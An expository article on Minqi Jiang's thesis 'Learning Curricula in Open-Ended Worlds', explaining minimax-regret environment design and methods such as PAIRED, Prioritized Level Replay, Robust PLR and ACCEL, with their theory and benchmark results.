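# Minqi Jiang's PhD thesis "Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds"

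## The question the thesis asks, and why it builds on regret

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* is the doctoral thesis that Minqi Jiang submitted to University College London in September 2023. Jiang asks how an artificial agent learning in a simulated world can have an endless supply of training tasks suited to its current ability. Chapters 3 to 6 rework four papers that Jiang wrote with colleagues in 2021 and 2022. *Prioritized Level Replay* introduced PLR, a method that returns to past tasks from which the agent still seems to have something to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gave PLR a theory and changed the method to fit it, producing Robust PLR. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to the tasks, and *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised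 Environment Design* introduced SAMPLR, which corrects a bias that a curriculum can create. The thesis brings all four under one framework, Unsupervised Environment Design (UED), which Jiang regards as a step toward more general agents.

Jiang criticizes machine learning for relying on problems that people choose in advance. In supervised learning, people also supply the data, and a program learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and gathers its own data by acting, but it does so inside a simulator whose problem a researcher has already chosen. Once the program has mastered that problem, further practice there teaches it very little. Jiang wants to make choosing the problem part of the learning process.

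### Levels, and who sets them

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each step, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed so far into the next action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

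*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework that Jiang adopts. One example is the paper's maze, a grid with 169 usable tiles, of which the agent sees only a five-by-five patch at a time. The agent earns $1 - 0.9\,M/T$ if it reaches the goal at step $M$, out of a limit of $T$ steps, and nothing if it never reaches the goal. A *level*, which Jiang also calls a task, is one layout of walls, start and goal.

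The developer of such an environment fixes the rules (how the agent moves, what earns a reward) and leaves some parameters free, here the positions of the objects. Dennis and colleagues call such an environment *underspecified* and write $\theta$ for a setting of its free parameters. Each $\theta$ yields one level. The small maze has more than $10^{40}$ possible levels, even with at most 50 walls. The agent in training is called the student, and whatever process sets $\theta$ for it is called the teacher.

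The simplest teacher draws $\theta$ at random, which is called domain randomization. Randomly placed walls seldom form corridors or rooms, so a student may train for a very long time without encountering anything like a real maze. A random teacher also doesn't adapt to the student, so a beginner gets the same mixture of levels as an expert. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) report in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that random levels can compete with more elaborate methods in simple environments but fall behind as environments grow more complex.

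Earlier methods for building curricula automatically assume a target, a set of tasks on which the agent must eventually do well. The teacher can then judge a practice level by how much it helps the agent on those tasks. UED starts with only the task space. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that will pick objects out of warehouse bins. Its developers can easily describe the positions the objects might take, but they don't have a good idea of how the objects will typically lie. Without a target, it is not obvious what makes one practice level better than another.

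### Choosing without odds

Dennis and colleagues noticed that decision theorists had long studied much the same question, which is known as decision-making under ignorance. Someone must choose an action whose result depends on the state of the world, without knowing how likely each state is. A developer whose agent must work in unknown conditions faces this problem, where the policy is the action and the level is the state of the world.

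Jiang explains the competing rules with the example of an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The first three columns of figures below give the payoffs, and the other three follow from them.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
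| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

A vendor who treats the three kinds of weather as equally likely and maximizes expected utility picks the medium order, which has an average payoff of 400. The vendor would also pick it under maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, because its lowest payoff is 200, compared with 150 and 100 for the other orders.

*Regret* is the difference between the vendor's payoff and the best payoff any order would have earned in the same weather. The best possible payoffs are 250 in the cold, 500 in warm weather and 750 in the heat. A small order has regrets of 0 in the cold, 300 in warm weather and 600 in the heat. In the same sequence, a medium order has regrets of 50, 0 and 250, and a large order has regrets of 150, 200 and 0. The largest regret is 600 for the small order, 250 for the medium and 200 for the large, so a vendor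 who wants to minimize the largest regret places the large order.

The large order may not be this vendor's best choice, since it does slightly worse on average and can bring in as little as 100. But that average depends on made-up odds. If the chance of heat rises from a third to two fifths, with the rest split evenly between cold and warm, the large order also has the better average. A vendor with good weather records should use them. Minimax regret is a rule for people without such records, and UED deliberately puts the developer in that position.

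For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, let $U(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for that level. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta),$$

and a minimax regret policy is one that satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

Each decision rule corresponds to a kind of teacher. Domain randomization treats all levels as equally likely, which is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. A teacher that looks for the levels with the lowest return follows maximin. Dennis and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, every ranking of policies that meets two mild conditions corresponds to some way of choosing levels in response to the policy. The ranking must never prefer a policy whose best result is worse than another's worst result, and it must treat policies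 with the same certain outcome as equal. Choosing a teacher is in effect choosing a decision rule, so the choice needs an argument.

Their main argument for regret concerns tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose that successes score between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0. One policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and a second scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first, which never succeeds, because its worst score is one point higher. Averaging can also select the wrong policy. A policy that scores 75 on each of five levels always succeeds, but its average is lower than that of any policy that scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth (75 against 80). Minimax regret selects the better policy in both cases. If there are five such rivals, each failing on a different level, the steady policy has a largest regret of 25, while each rival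 has 100, because the other rivals score 100 on the level where it scores 0.

The general result requires two conditions. First, the gap between the lowest score for a success and the highest score for a failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either class. Second, a single policy must be able to succeed wherever success is possible, which is a strong assumption. That policy's regret always stays below the gap, whereas any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret cannot select the failing policy.

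A newer argument concerns the goal an agent learns to pursue. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to head for the corner and ignore the cheese, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which the two goals call for different behavior, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that always heads for the corner can still count as well trained. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum cannot fail in this way. Its expected return on any later mixture of levels from the same space is within $\varepsilon$ of the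 best possible, because a regret-seeking teacher would have chosen training levels with the cheese outside the corner.

That proof assumes that the student can see which level it is in (a modified bound covers students that can only partly observe this) and that the reward stays correct on the rare levels. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained with domain randomization did misgeneralize. Agents trained with regret-based methods misgeneralized less, though these methods did not always find the minimax regret policy.

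### The game between student and teacher

UED turns the rule into a training method by setting up a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher chooses levels to maximize the student's regret. The student learns to maximize its return on those levels, which on a given level is the same as minimizing regret. In the idealized game, the student has a minimax regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

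The ice-cream vendor can play this game against the weather if orders may be random. At equilibrium, the vendor places the large order with probability 5/9 and the medium one with probability 4/9, and the weather is warm with probability 5/9 and hot with probability 4/9. The vendor's largest expected regret is then about 111, compared with 200 for a fixed large order. Cold days never occur in this equilibrium because the vendor's expected regret on a cold day would be only about 106, less than the 111 on a warm or hot day.

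Regret also keeps the teacher away from pointless levels. A teacher rewarded only for low student returns can wall off the goal, which teaches the student nothing. As Jiang and colleagues point out, even the best policy scores zero on such a level, so its regret is zero and a regret-seeking teacher gains nothing by it. A level the student has already mastered has no regret either. The teacher therefore favors levels that some policy can solve better than the student does now, and it has to find new ones as the student improves. Under reward conditions like those above, a student at equilibrium can solve every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still frames the field around this guarantee.

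But regret depends on the best possible return, which nobody knows for a new maze. Dennis and colleagues therefore add a second student in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist stands in for the best policy. In each round the teacher, itself a neural network, builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then up to 50 walls, one at a time. Both students play the maze several times. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The teacher and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it. Both students can instead learn from the maze's ordinary reward.

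Because of the bonus for speed, the teacher gets the most reward from the easiest maze on which the protagonist still fails, not the hardest one the antagonist can solve. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that finds the goal in 25 steps receives 0.91, and one that needs 200 steps receives 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the teacher's reward is more than three times as high for the shorter one. Difficulty therefore rises as the protagonist catches up. In tests by Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED students solved unfamiliar mazes more often than students trained by random or worst-case teachers.

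The proof that PAIRED yields a minimax regret policy requires that the three players be in equilibrium and that the teacher and antagonist be playing their best *joint* response to the protagonist. Without the second condition, the three can settle on one easy maze that both students solve perfectly. The antagonist cannot gain by changing its policy because it already does as well as possible on that maze, and the teacher cannot gain by switching to a harder maze because the antagonist has never learned to solve one. In this case, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

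Monette and colleagues doubt that training reaches any equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues analyse a finite table of strategies and payoffs, but PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks on both sides, and optimization theory does not guarantee in general that this process converges. Monette and colleagues replace the level-building network with a list of probabilities over a fixed set of levels, and add a bonus for spreading those probabilities out. If the teacher then learns much faster than the student, they prove that training converges to a point where neither side can improve by a small step. This is weaker than a full equilibrium, but training can reach it. Their practical version relaxes several of the proof's assumptions because doing so improves performance, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

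### When the worst regret stops falling

The most serious objection to minimax regret applies even if everything converges. In the vendor example, if frost on the window signals a cold day, a vendor who learned to read the frost could place a small order that morning and have no regret. But the opponent never sends a cold day, so the vendor never gets the chance to learn this. The vendor cannot tell warm days from hot ones in advance, so the regret of 111 on those days cannot fall, and the opponent never switches to cold days.

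*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Jiang and Michael Dennis, calls this *regret stagnation*. Its example mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, in which the agent must turn left or right at a fork without any clue to where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The student can do no better than guess, for an expected return of 0, while a policy made for that particular T-maze would earn 1, so the student's regret can't fall below 1. In the ordinary mazes the return is at most 0.9, and so is the regret. A perfect regret-seeking teacher therefore ends up choosing each of the two T-mazes half the time and never an ordinary maze, although a student could learn to solve the ordinary mazes without guessing any worse at the fork. The resulting student satisfies minimax regret but may be very bad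 at ordinary mazes.

One response is to rank levels by *learnability* instead of regret. When each episode either succeeds or fails, a level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate. This score is highest for levels the student solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it, citing evidence that the usual estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability. Training can still stagnate, however, because a student that guesses at the fork of a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives that level the highest possible score.

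Beukman and colleagues still use regret, but they play the game in stages. The first stage is the ordinary game. Once it settles, they freeze the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher was using. The teacher then chooses among the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only in situations that aren't already frozen. They repeat this until the teacher has used every level. The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* policy. The name alludes to refinements of equilibrium in game theory that require sensible play even at points the game never reaches.

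Such a policy keeps the original minimax regret guarantee, and at each stage the worst-case regret on the levels not yet used either falls or stays the same. It may not reach the lowest worst-case regret possible on those levels alone, because the frozen behaviour can prevent this. The T-mazes don't cause this problem because they look different from ordinary mazes. The student keeps guessing at the fork in the T-mazes and learns the ordinary mazes in the second stage.

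ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is the algorithm that does this. Beukman and colleagues compared it with Robust PLR, giving the teacher exact regret instead of an estimate. In the T-maze experiment, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi did better. ReMiDi also did better when the teacher could blindfold the student, although Robust PLR still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

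The clearest result came from a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The teacher could show the student the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the stakes by ten. A student guessing among hidden levers has a regret of nearly 20, while a level with a visible answer can have a regret of at most 2, so a teacher that seeks high regret gains nothing by showing the answer. When the answer was hidden, ReMiDi and Robust PLR both guessed correctly about one time in 64. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right, and Robust PLR failed for lack of practice. In simulated robot walking, with a second type of level that required an arbitrary action the robot could not observe, ReMiDi scored 257 to Robust PLR's −50 with a four-legged "ant" body and 344 to 126 with a two-legged walker.

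Beukman and colleagues designed the environments in these demonstrations to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. When one policy can do well on every level, there is no irreducible regret. The rough regret estimates used in practice also seem to make a teacher less likely to keep choosing levels where regret cannot be reduced. Beukman and colleagues expect stagnation to matter more as these estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise on which levels. Its designers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

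## Choosing which levels to replay: PLR and Robust PLR

Unlike PAIRED, which trains a neural network to build levels, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) takes levels from the simulator's existing random generator and decides which ones the student should play again. The simulator only has to give each level an identifier, such as its random seed, and reload the level on request. The student replays each level with its current policy, so it learns from new experience rather than old recordings.

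### How PLR picks a level

At the start of each episode, PLR chooses at random whether to replay an old level or draw a new one. When the set of training levels is fixed, Jiang sets the probability of a replay to the fraction of levels the student has already seen, so replays become more common as training goes on. The student plays the level, PLR scores it, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

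The score comes from the student's own predictions. Alongside the policy, the learning algorithm trains a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return still to come from situation $s$. After each step, a reward $r_t$ and a new prediction arrive, and the gap between these and the old prediction is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. From each step $t$ onward, PLR adds up the remaining errors, giving less weight to distant ones:

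$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights shrink. The level's score is the average of the absolute values $|A_t|$ over the episode.

Jiang expects these errors to be largest at the edge of the student's ability, and calls this the value correction hypothesis. For example, suppose mazes give a reward only at the goal. The value function correctly predicts failure in mazes that are far too hard, where the student fails every time, and success in mazes the student has mastered. Its predictions are often wrong in mazes the student has begun to solve occasionally, because the returns there keep changing.

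PLR next ranks the levels it has seen by score, with the highest score at rank 1, and gives level $i$ the probability

$$P_S(i) = \frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}.$$

A small $\beta$ concentrates replay on the top-ranked levels. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Jiang's main experiments, the top level has 1,024 times the weight of the second.

A score also goes out of date, because it reflects the policy as it was when the student last played the level. PLR therefore sometimes picks levels by staleness. If $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which level $i$ last came up, its staleness probability $P_C(i)$ is proportional to $c - C_i$. The full replay rule mixes the two:

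$$P_{\mathrm{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

In Jiang's tests, PLR did considerably worse than uniform sampling when it used scores alone ($\rho = 0$) or staleness alone ($\rho = 1$). A mix of the two with $\rho = 0.1$ worked well.

### Gains on unseen levels

The main test used Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games with generated levels. For each game, Jiang trained students on 200 levels for 25 million steps, tested them on unseen levels and repeated this 10 times. PLR's average test return was 128% of that from uniform sampling. UCB-DrAC, a data-augmentation method that alters the images the student sees, reached 130%. The two combined reached 176%, which is 36% above UCB-DrAC alone (Jiang writes 28%, which doesn't match the scores in the accompanying table). On Procgen's harder setting, with five runs, PLR reached 135% and the combination 183%.

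The gains varied widely between games. PLR raised the test return from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish and left it at 5.5 in Maze. In Dodgeball, PLR on its own raised the return only from 1.7 to 1.8, but adding it to UCB-DrAC raised that method's return from 5.1 to 10.3. PLR's improvement over uniform sampling was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games.

Procgen levels have no difficulty labels, so Jiang tested the value correction hypothesis on grid worlds built with the MiniGrid toolkit, whose levels can be labeled by difficulty using features such as the number of rooms. PLR had no access to these labels, but the levels it chose grew harder during training. In the most difficult of these worlds, no useful curriculum appeared for about the first 4,000 updates. Even so, students trained there with PLR on only 6,000 levels ended with a higher average test return than students who sampled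 uniformly from all roughly 4 billion levels. Each plot of difficulty over time comes from a single run, so the plots don't establish that such a curriculum always arises.

### Two teachers

None of this shows that PLR leads to a minimax regret policy. To get such a result, Jiang and colleagues place PLR and PAIRED in one family, Dual Curriculum Design. A student in this family has up to two teachers, a *generator* that makes new levels and a *curator* that picks old ones for replay. PAIRED uses a trained generator and no curator. PLR uses a random generator and a curator, and domain randomization uses only a random generator.

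Suppose that the curator seeks regret and supplies a share $p$ of the training episodes, while random levels supply the rest. Let all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, and let $R^*$ be the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student's policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \le R^* + 2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p).$$

The proof compares the student's policy, which is best for the whole mixture, with the best policy for the curator's levels alone. Removing the random levels can change either policy's average return by at most $(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$. The student's policy therefore falls short of the other on those levels by at most twice that amount.

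The bound is loose. If random levels make up half of training, it allows an excess equal to the whole range of returns, so it rules out nothing. If they make up 5%, it allows an excess of a tenth of the range. Jiang also gives an example in which the random levels do real harm. With 100 levels, a curator's share of one half and suitable values for the other constants, the returns are as follows.

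| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Each of the other 98 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist $\pi_0$ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist $\pi_1$ | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Compromise $\pi_2$ | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Compromise $\pi_3$ | 0 | 60 | 30 |

At equilibrium, the curator picks levels 0 and 1 equally often. A specialist averages 50 on the curator's levels and 1 on random ones, or 25.5 overall. (Jiang's calculation treats the 1 as zero, which makes little difference with this many levels.) A compromise averages 30 on both kinds, so the student mixes the two compromises evenly. It then expects 30 out of a possible 100 on level 0, a regret of 70. Mixing the two specialists evenly would limit the worst regret to 50. If the student trained only on the curator's levels, it would choose this mixture, because the specialists would average 50 and the compromises only 30.

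For this reason, Robust PLR trains the policy only on replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels, but the algorithm only scores them and stores the promising ones. With a replay rate of one half, the algorithm trains on only half of the student's experience. Jiang calls this counterintuitive because training on less data improves the guarantee.

The same theorem covers a hybrid called REPAIRED, which replaces the random generator with PAIRED's trained teacher and gives each of the two students its own store of levels. Both teachers maximize regret, so the extra term disappears and the student has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

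### Mazes and racing tracks

Jiang compared these methods on the maze task and on a car-racing game in which the student sees only pixels. Each training maze had at most 25 wall blocks. The maze scores below are average solve rates on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze after 250 million steps. The racing scores are average returns on 20 tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits after 5 million steps. Each method had 10 training runs.

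| Method | Mazes solved | Formula 1 return |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR's lead in the mazes depends on whether one measures training in steps or in policy updates. At 250 million steps, the standard errors of the two PLR versions overlap. After 500 million steps, when Robust PLR had made as many policy updates as PLR had at 250 million, it solved 70% of the mazes, a statistically significant advantage. That comparison is fair if updates use most of the compute, but less so if simulation does. The racing result is stronger, because Robust PLR outperformed PLR there with the same amount of driving and half as many updates.

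Robust PLR also beat AttentionAgent, the best earlier agent for the racing game, which averaged 477 after 8.2 billion training steps. This comparison is less reliable because Jiang had only one trained copy of AttentionAgent. That copy outscored Robust PLR on 10 of the 20 circuits, including Monaco (835 to 486), but scored −192 on the American circuit, where Robust PLR averaged 381.

The maze results also depend on the number of blocks. When the budget rose to 50 blocks, random mazes had enough structure for agents to learn the task, and domain randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after about 500 million steps. PAIRED did worse than domain randomization when both had 50 blocks. Jiang points out that the random baseline in the original PAIRED experiments had only 25, so some of PAIRED's reported advantage may have come from having more blocks.

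PAIRED collapsed on the racing tracks because the antagonist got ahead early and the teacher then found simple tracks that happened to suit it. The protagonist learned almost nothing from these tracks. Jiang suggests that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train a level-building teacher.

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later traced PAIRED's trouble to two faults: the teacher settled too early on a narrow set of designs, and the protagonist could fall so far behind the antagonist that it never recovered. They addressed the first with a bonus for varied choices and the second by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With such changes, PAIRED transferred better than Robust PLR on the racing tracks and about as well as ACCEL, the thesis's level-editing method, in mazes. A trained teacher can therefore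 compete with replay, though it needs more support.

### What the scores measure

Robust PLR's guarantee applies only to a student at equilibrium, and Jiang doesn't prove that training reaches equilibrium. The guarantee also assumes a curator that always finds the levels with the most regret, but the real curator can choose only among levels that the random generator has happened to produce, and it picks some of those for staleness. Finally, the guarantee requires the student's true regret, which the curator can't compute.

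In place of true regret, Jiang offers two estimators. *Positive value loss* is the original PLR score with every negative $A_t$ set to zero, so it counts only the moments when an episode went better than predicted:

$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t,\,0).$$

*Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the value function's predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the student has ever had on that level:

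$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

Both scores use the student's past performance in place of the best possible performance, so they tend to be too low. If the student has never solved a maze, $R_{\max}$ is zero and MaxMC can't be high, even if a good policy would reach the goal in a few steps. The scores can also be too high, because an inaccurate value function can produce a positive score on a level the student already plays perfectly.

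In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They built JaxNav, a navigation task in which a simulated robot senses obstacles by laser, and took their best student trained by PLR with MaxMC. They collected 2,500 levels on which its success rate was spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then computed both scores on each level. MaxMC was uncorrelated with learnability (the success rate times the failure rate) and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. A curator that relies on either score will spend much of the student's time on levels it can already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. They analyzed only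 one student in one environment, so the scores may be more informative elsewhere.

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success directly. By default, it pauses after every 50 rounds of training to try the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the levels in each training batch come from this store and half are new random ones. Robust PLR avoids this mixture for theoretical reasons, but Sampling for Learnability still beat domain randomization and PLR in all four test settings, and ACCEL in the three that included it. Much of the evidence comes from a new test that samples 10,000 solvable levels and measures each student's success on the ones it handles worst. In MiniGrid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed levels, and Sampling for Learnability did better only on this harder test.

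Rutherford and colleagues also tested a version of their method that closely approximated true regret by sampling only solvable levels and scoring each by the student's failure rate. This version performed as well as learnability in single-robot JaxNav, which suggests that the problem is the regret estimates, not regret itself. But it needed to know which levels were solvable. Without that filter it did poorly, because impossible levels have the highest failure rate. Learnability avoids this problem, but it applies only to tasks that end in either success or failure, and it requires a lot of extra simulation.

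### Newer scores

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) keep regret as the goal and try to estimate it better. They train a second network to predict what the student will observe next, and add its average error to positive value loss. They reason that a student may fall short because it misjudges what its actions will do, and errors in the value function only partly reveal this. They also give higher priority to levels that seem to help with other levels. They measure this benefit as *Co-Learnability*, the average drop in estimated regret on the next batch of replayed levels after the student trains on a level.

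TRACED uses these scores inside ACCEL. On 12 unfamiliar mazes, it solved 66% after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for Robust PLR. Robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000 updates, so the benefit of TRACED in mazes is mostly faster learning. In a two-legged walking task, TRACED's average return was 90 after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL's was 50 after 10,000 and 63 after 20,000. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as Sampling for Learnability over three runs.

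It is unclear which of TRACED's two additions, prediction error or Co-Learnability, contributes more. In one maze experiment, removing prediction error cut the solve rate from 70% to 40%, while removing Co-Learnability cut it only to 65%. In another, which removed each by setting its weight to zero, the solve rate was 60% without prediction error and 50% without Co-Learnability. Prediction error also may not always reflect regret, because a level with partly random events stays hard to predict however well the student plays it.

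Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop regret and ask how much a level would change the student. The algorithm makes a trial update on the level, measures how far the policy's parameters move, and then discards the update. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\lVert \phi_{\mathrm{new}} - \phi_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The justification is a first-order approximation. If an update follows the gradient of the objective on a level, the expected improvement is the gradient times the step. Since the gradient is the step divided by $\eta$, the improvement is the squared length of the step divided by $\eta$. Yuan and colleagues present this only as motivation, because real updates are not single, exact gradient steps. A noisy episode can also move the parameters far without improving the policy.

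On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best older method. In Craftax, a large survival game, PACE scored 0.694 and the best older method scored 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The experiments didn't include Sampling for Learnability, so they don't show which of the two newer ways of scoring levels is better.

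In PACE's maze test, the original PLR did better than Robust PLR and the other older methods, so Robust PLR's advantage over PLR is not universal. This doesn't refute the theory, because the two versions also used different scores, and the random mazes averaged about 74 blocks, far more than in Jiang's main experiment. Random levels that dense may be worth learning from.

All of these methods except TRACED, which edits stored levels, search among randomly generated levels. Jiang and Rutherford et al. both warn that this may fail in larger task spaces, where a random generator may almost never produce a useful level, whichever score is used to select levels.

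## Evolving levels and correcting the curriculum's bias: ACCEL and SAMPLR

Robust PLR gets new levels from a random generator, which creates each one from scratch. If it finds a maze that suits the student, it can replay that maze but can't use it to find similar ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes new levels by editing ones that have already proved useful.

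### How ACCEL builds levels

ACCEL keeps Robust PLR's store of levels and its way of choosing among them. After the student trains on a stored level, the algorithm copies the level and makes a few random changes. In a maze it adds or removes walls or moves the goal, and on a walking course it raises or lowers a setting such as stump height. The student plays the edited level without training, and the algorithm estimates the level's regret using positive value loss. If the estimate is high enough, the edited level enters the store, where it can be replayed and edited again. The algorithm can also draw new levels from the generator and test them in the same way. Because the student trains only on replayed levels, ACCEL keeps Robust PLR's minimax regret guarantee.

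The method assumes that regret changes gradually as a level is edited, so small edits to a high-regret level tend to produce other high-regret levels. But one extra wall may seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero, so it matters that the student tries each edited level before the algorithm stores it. Where the assumption holds, a series of small edits can make a level harder. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested copies of the student saved at four points in training. All four copies could solve the generation-27 version, but only the two most experienced copies still earned a high return at generation 63.

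### Mazes and rough ground

For the main maze test, Jiang ran each method five times for 20,000 policy updates and measured success on 12 kinds of unfamiliar maze. Domain randomization and Robust PLR used a generator that made mazes with up to 60 walls. One version of ACCEL used the same generator, and another began with empty rooms.

In the second task, BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot must cross ground with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough patches. Eight settings control the obstacles. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and an average score of 300 counts as solving the standard obstacle course. Each method was trained in 10 runs of 30,000 updates and tested on six courses.

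| Method | Mazes solved | Walker return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.62 | 61.1 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 102.5 |
| ACCEL, random starting levels | 0.88 | 140.9 |
| ACCEL, simple starting levels | 0.90 | 202.8 |

In the mazes, both versions of ACCEL beat Robust PLR by a statistically significant margin, and the choice of starting levels made little difference. In the walker environment, editing the same random courses that Robust PLR used raised the average return by 38 points, but the standard errors were 13 and 23, so chance could explain much of that gain. Starting from nearly flat ground added another 62 points. This easy start helps only in combination with editing. Robust PLR does not edit levels, so a generator that makes only easy courses would have left it with nothing harder to replay. Starting with easy levels also assumes that the simplest levels to build are the easiest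 to play, which Jiang points out is false in hide-and-seek, where removing objects can make the task harder.

Training on a broad range of levels did not seem to hurt the ACCEL student's performance on the standard obstacle course. It averaged 236 there, while an identical agent that Parker-Holder and colleagues trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239.

The students trained on 15×15 grids and were then tested on much larger mazes. On 51×51 grids, ACCEL solved 53% of the mazes, compared with 25% for Robust PLR. The successful students roughly followed the wall, a strategy that works when all the walls connect. On 101×101 grids, the two versions of ACCEL solved only 8% and 7%, while Robust PLR and domain randomization each solved 4%.

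To test whether the edits mattered, Jiang replaced them with an equal number of new random mazes. The average solve rate after 10,000 updates fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Robust PLR scored 0.69, so the gain from editing over a well-functioning replay method may be closer to 0.10 than 0.21. A neural network trained to make edits that raised estimated regret scored 0.74, slightly worse than random edits, so learning to design levels proved harder than searching for them, as it had with PAIRED.

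### One generalist or many specialists

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had already evolved obstacle courses for the same kind of walking robot in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET maintains a population of courses, each with its own agent. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can mutate that course. It keeps the new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favors courses unlike earlier ones. It also tries agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent when another does better.

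This indirect route can solve courses that direct training does not. Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained agents from scratch on each. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 required for success. The agents had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling.

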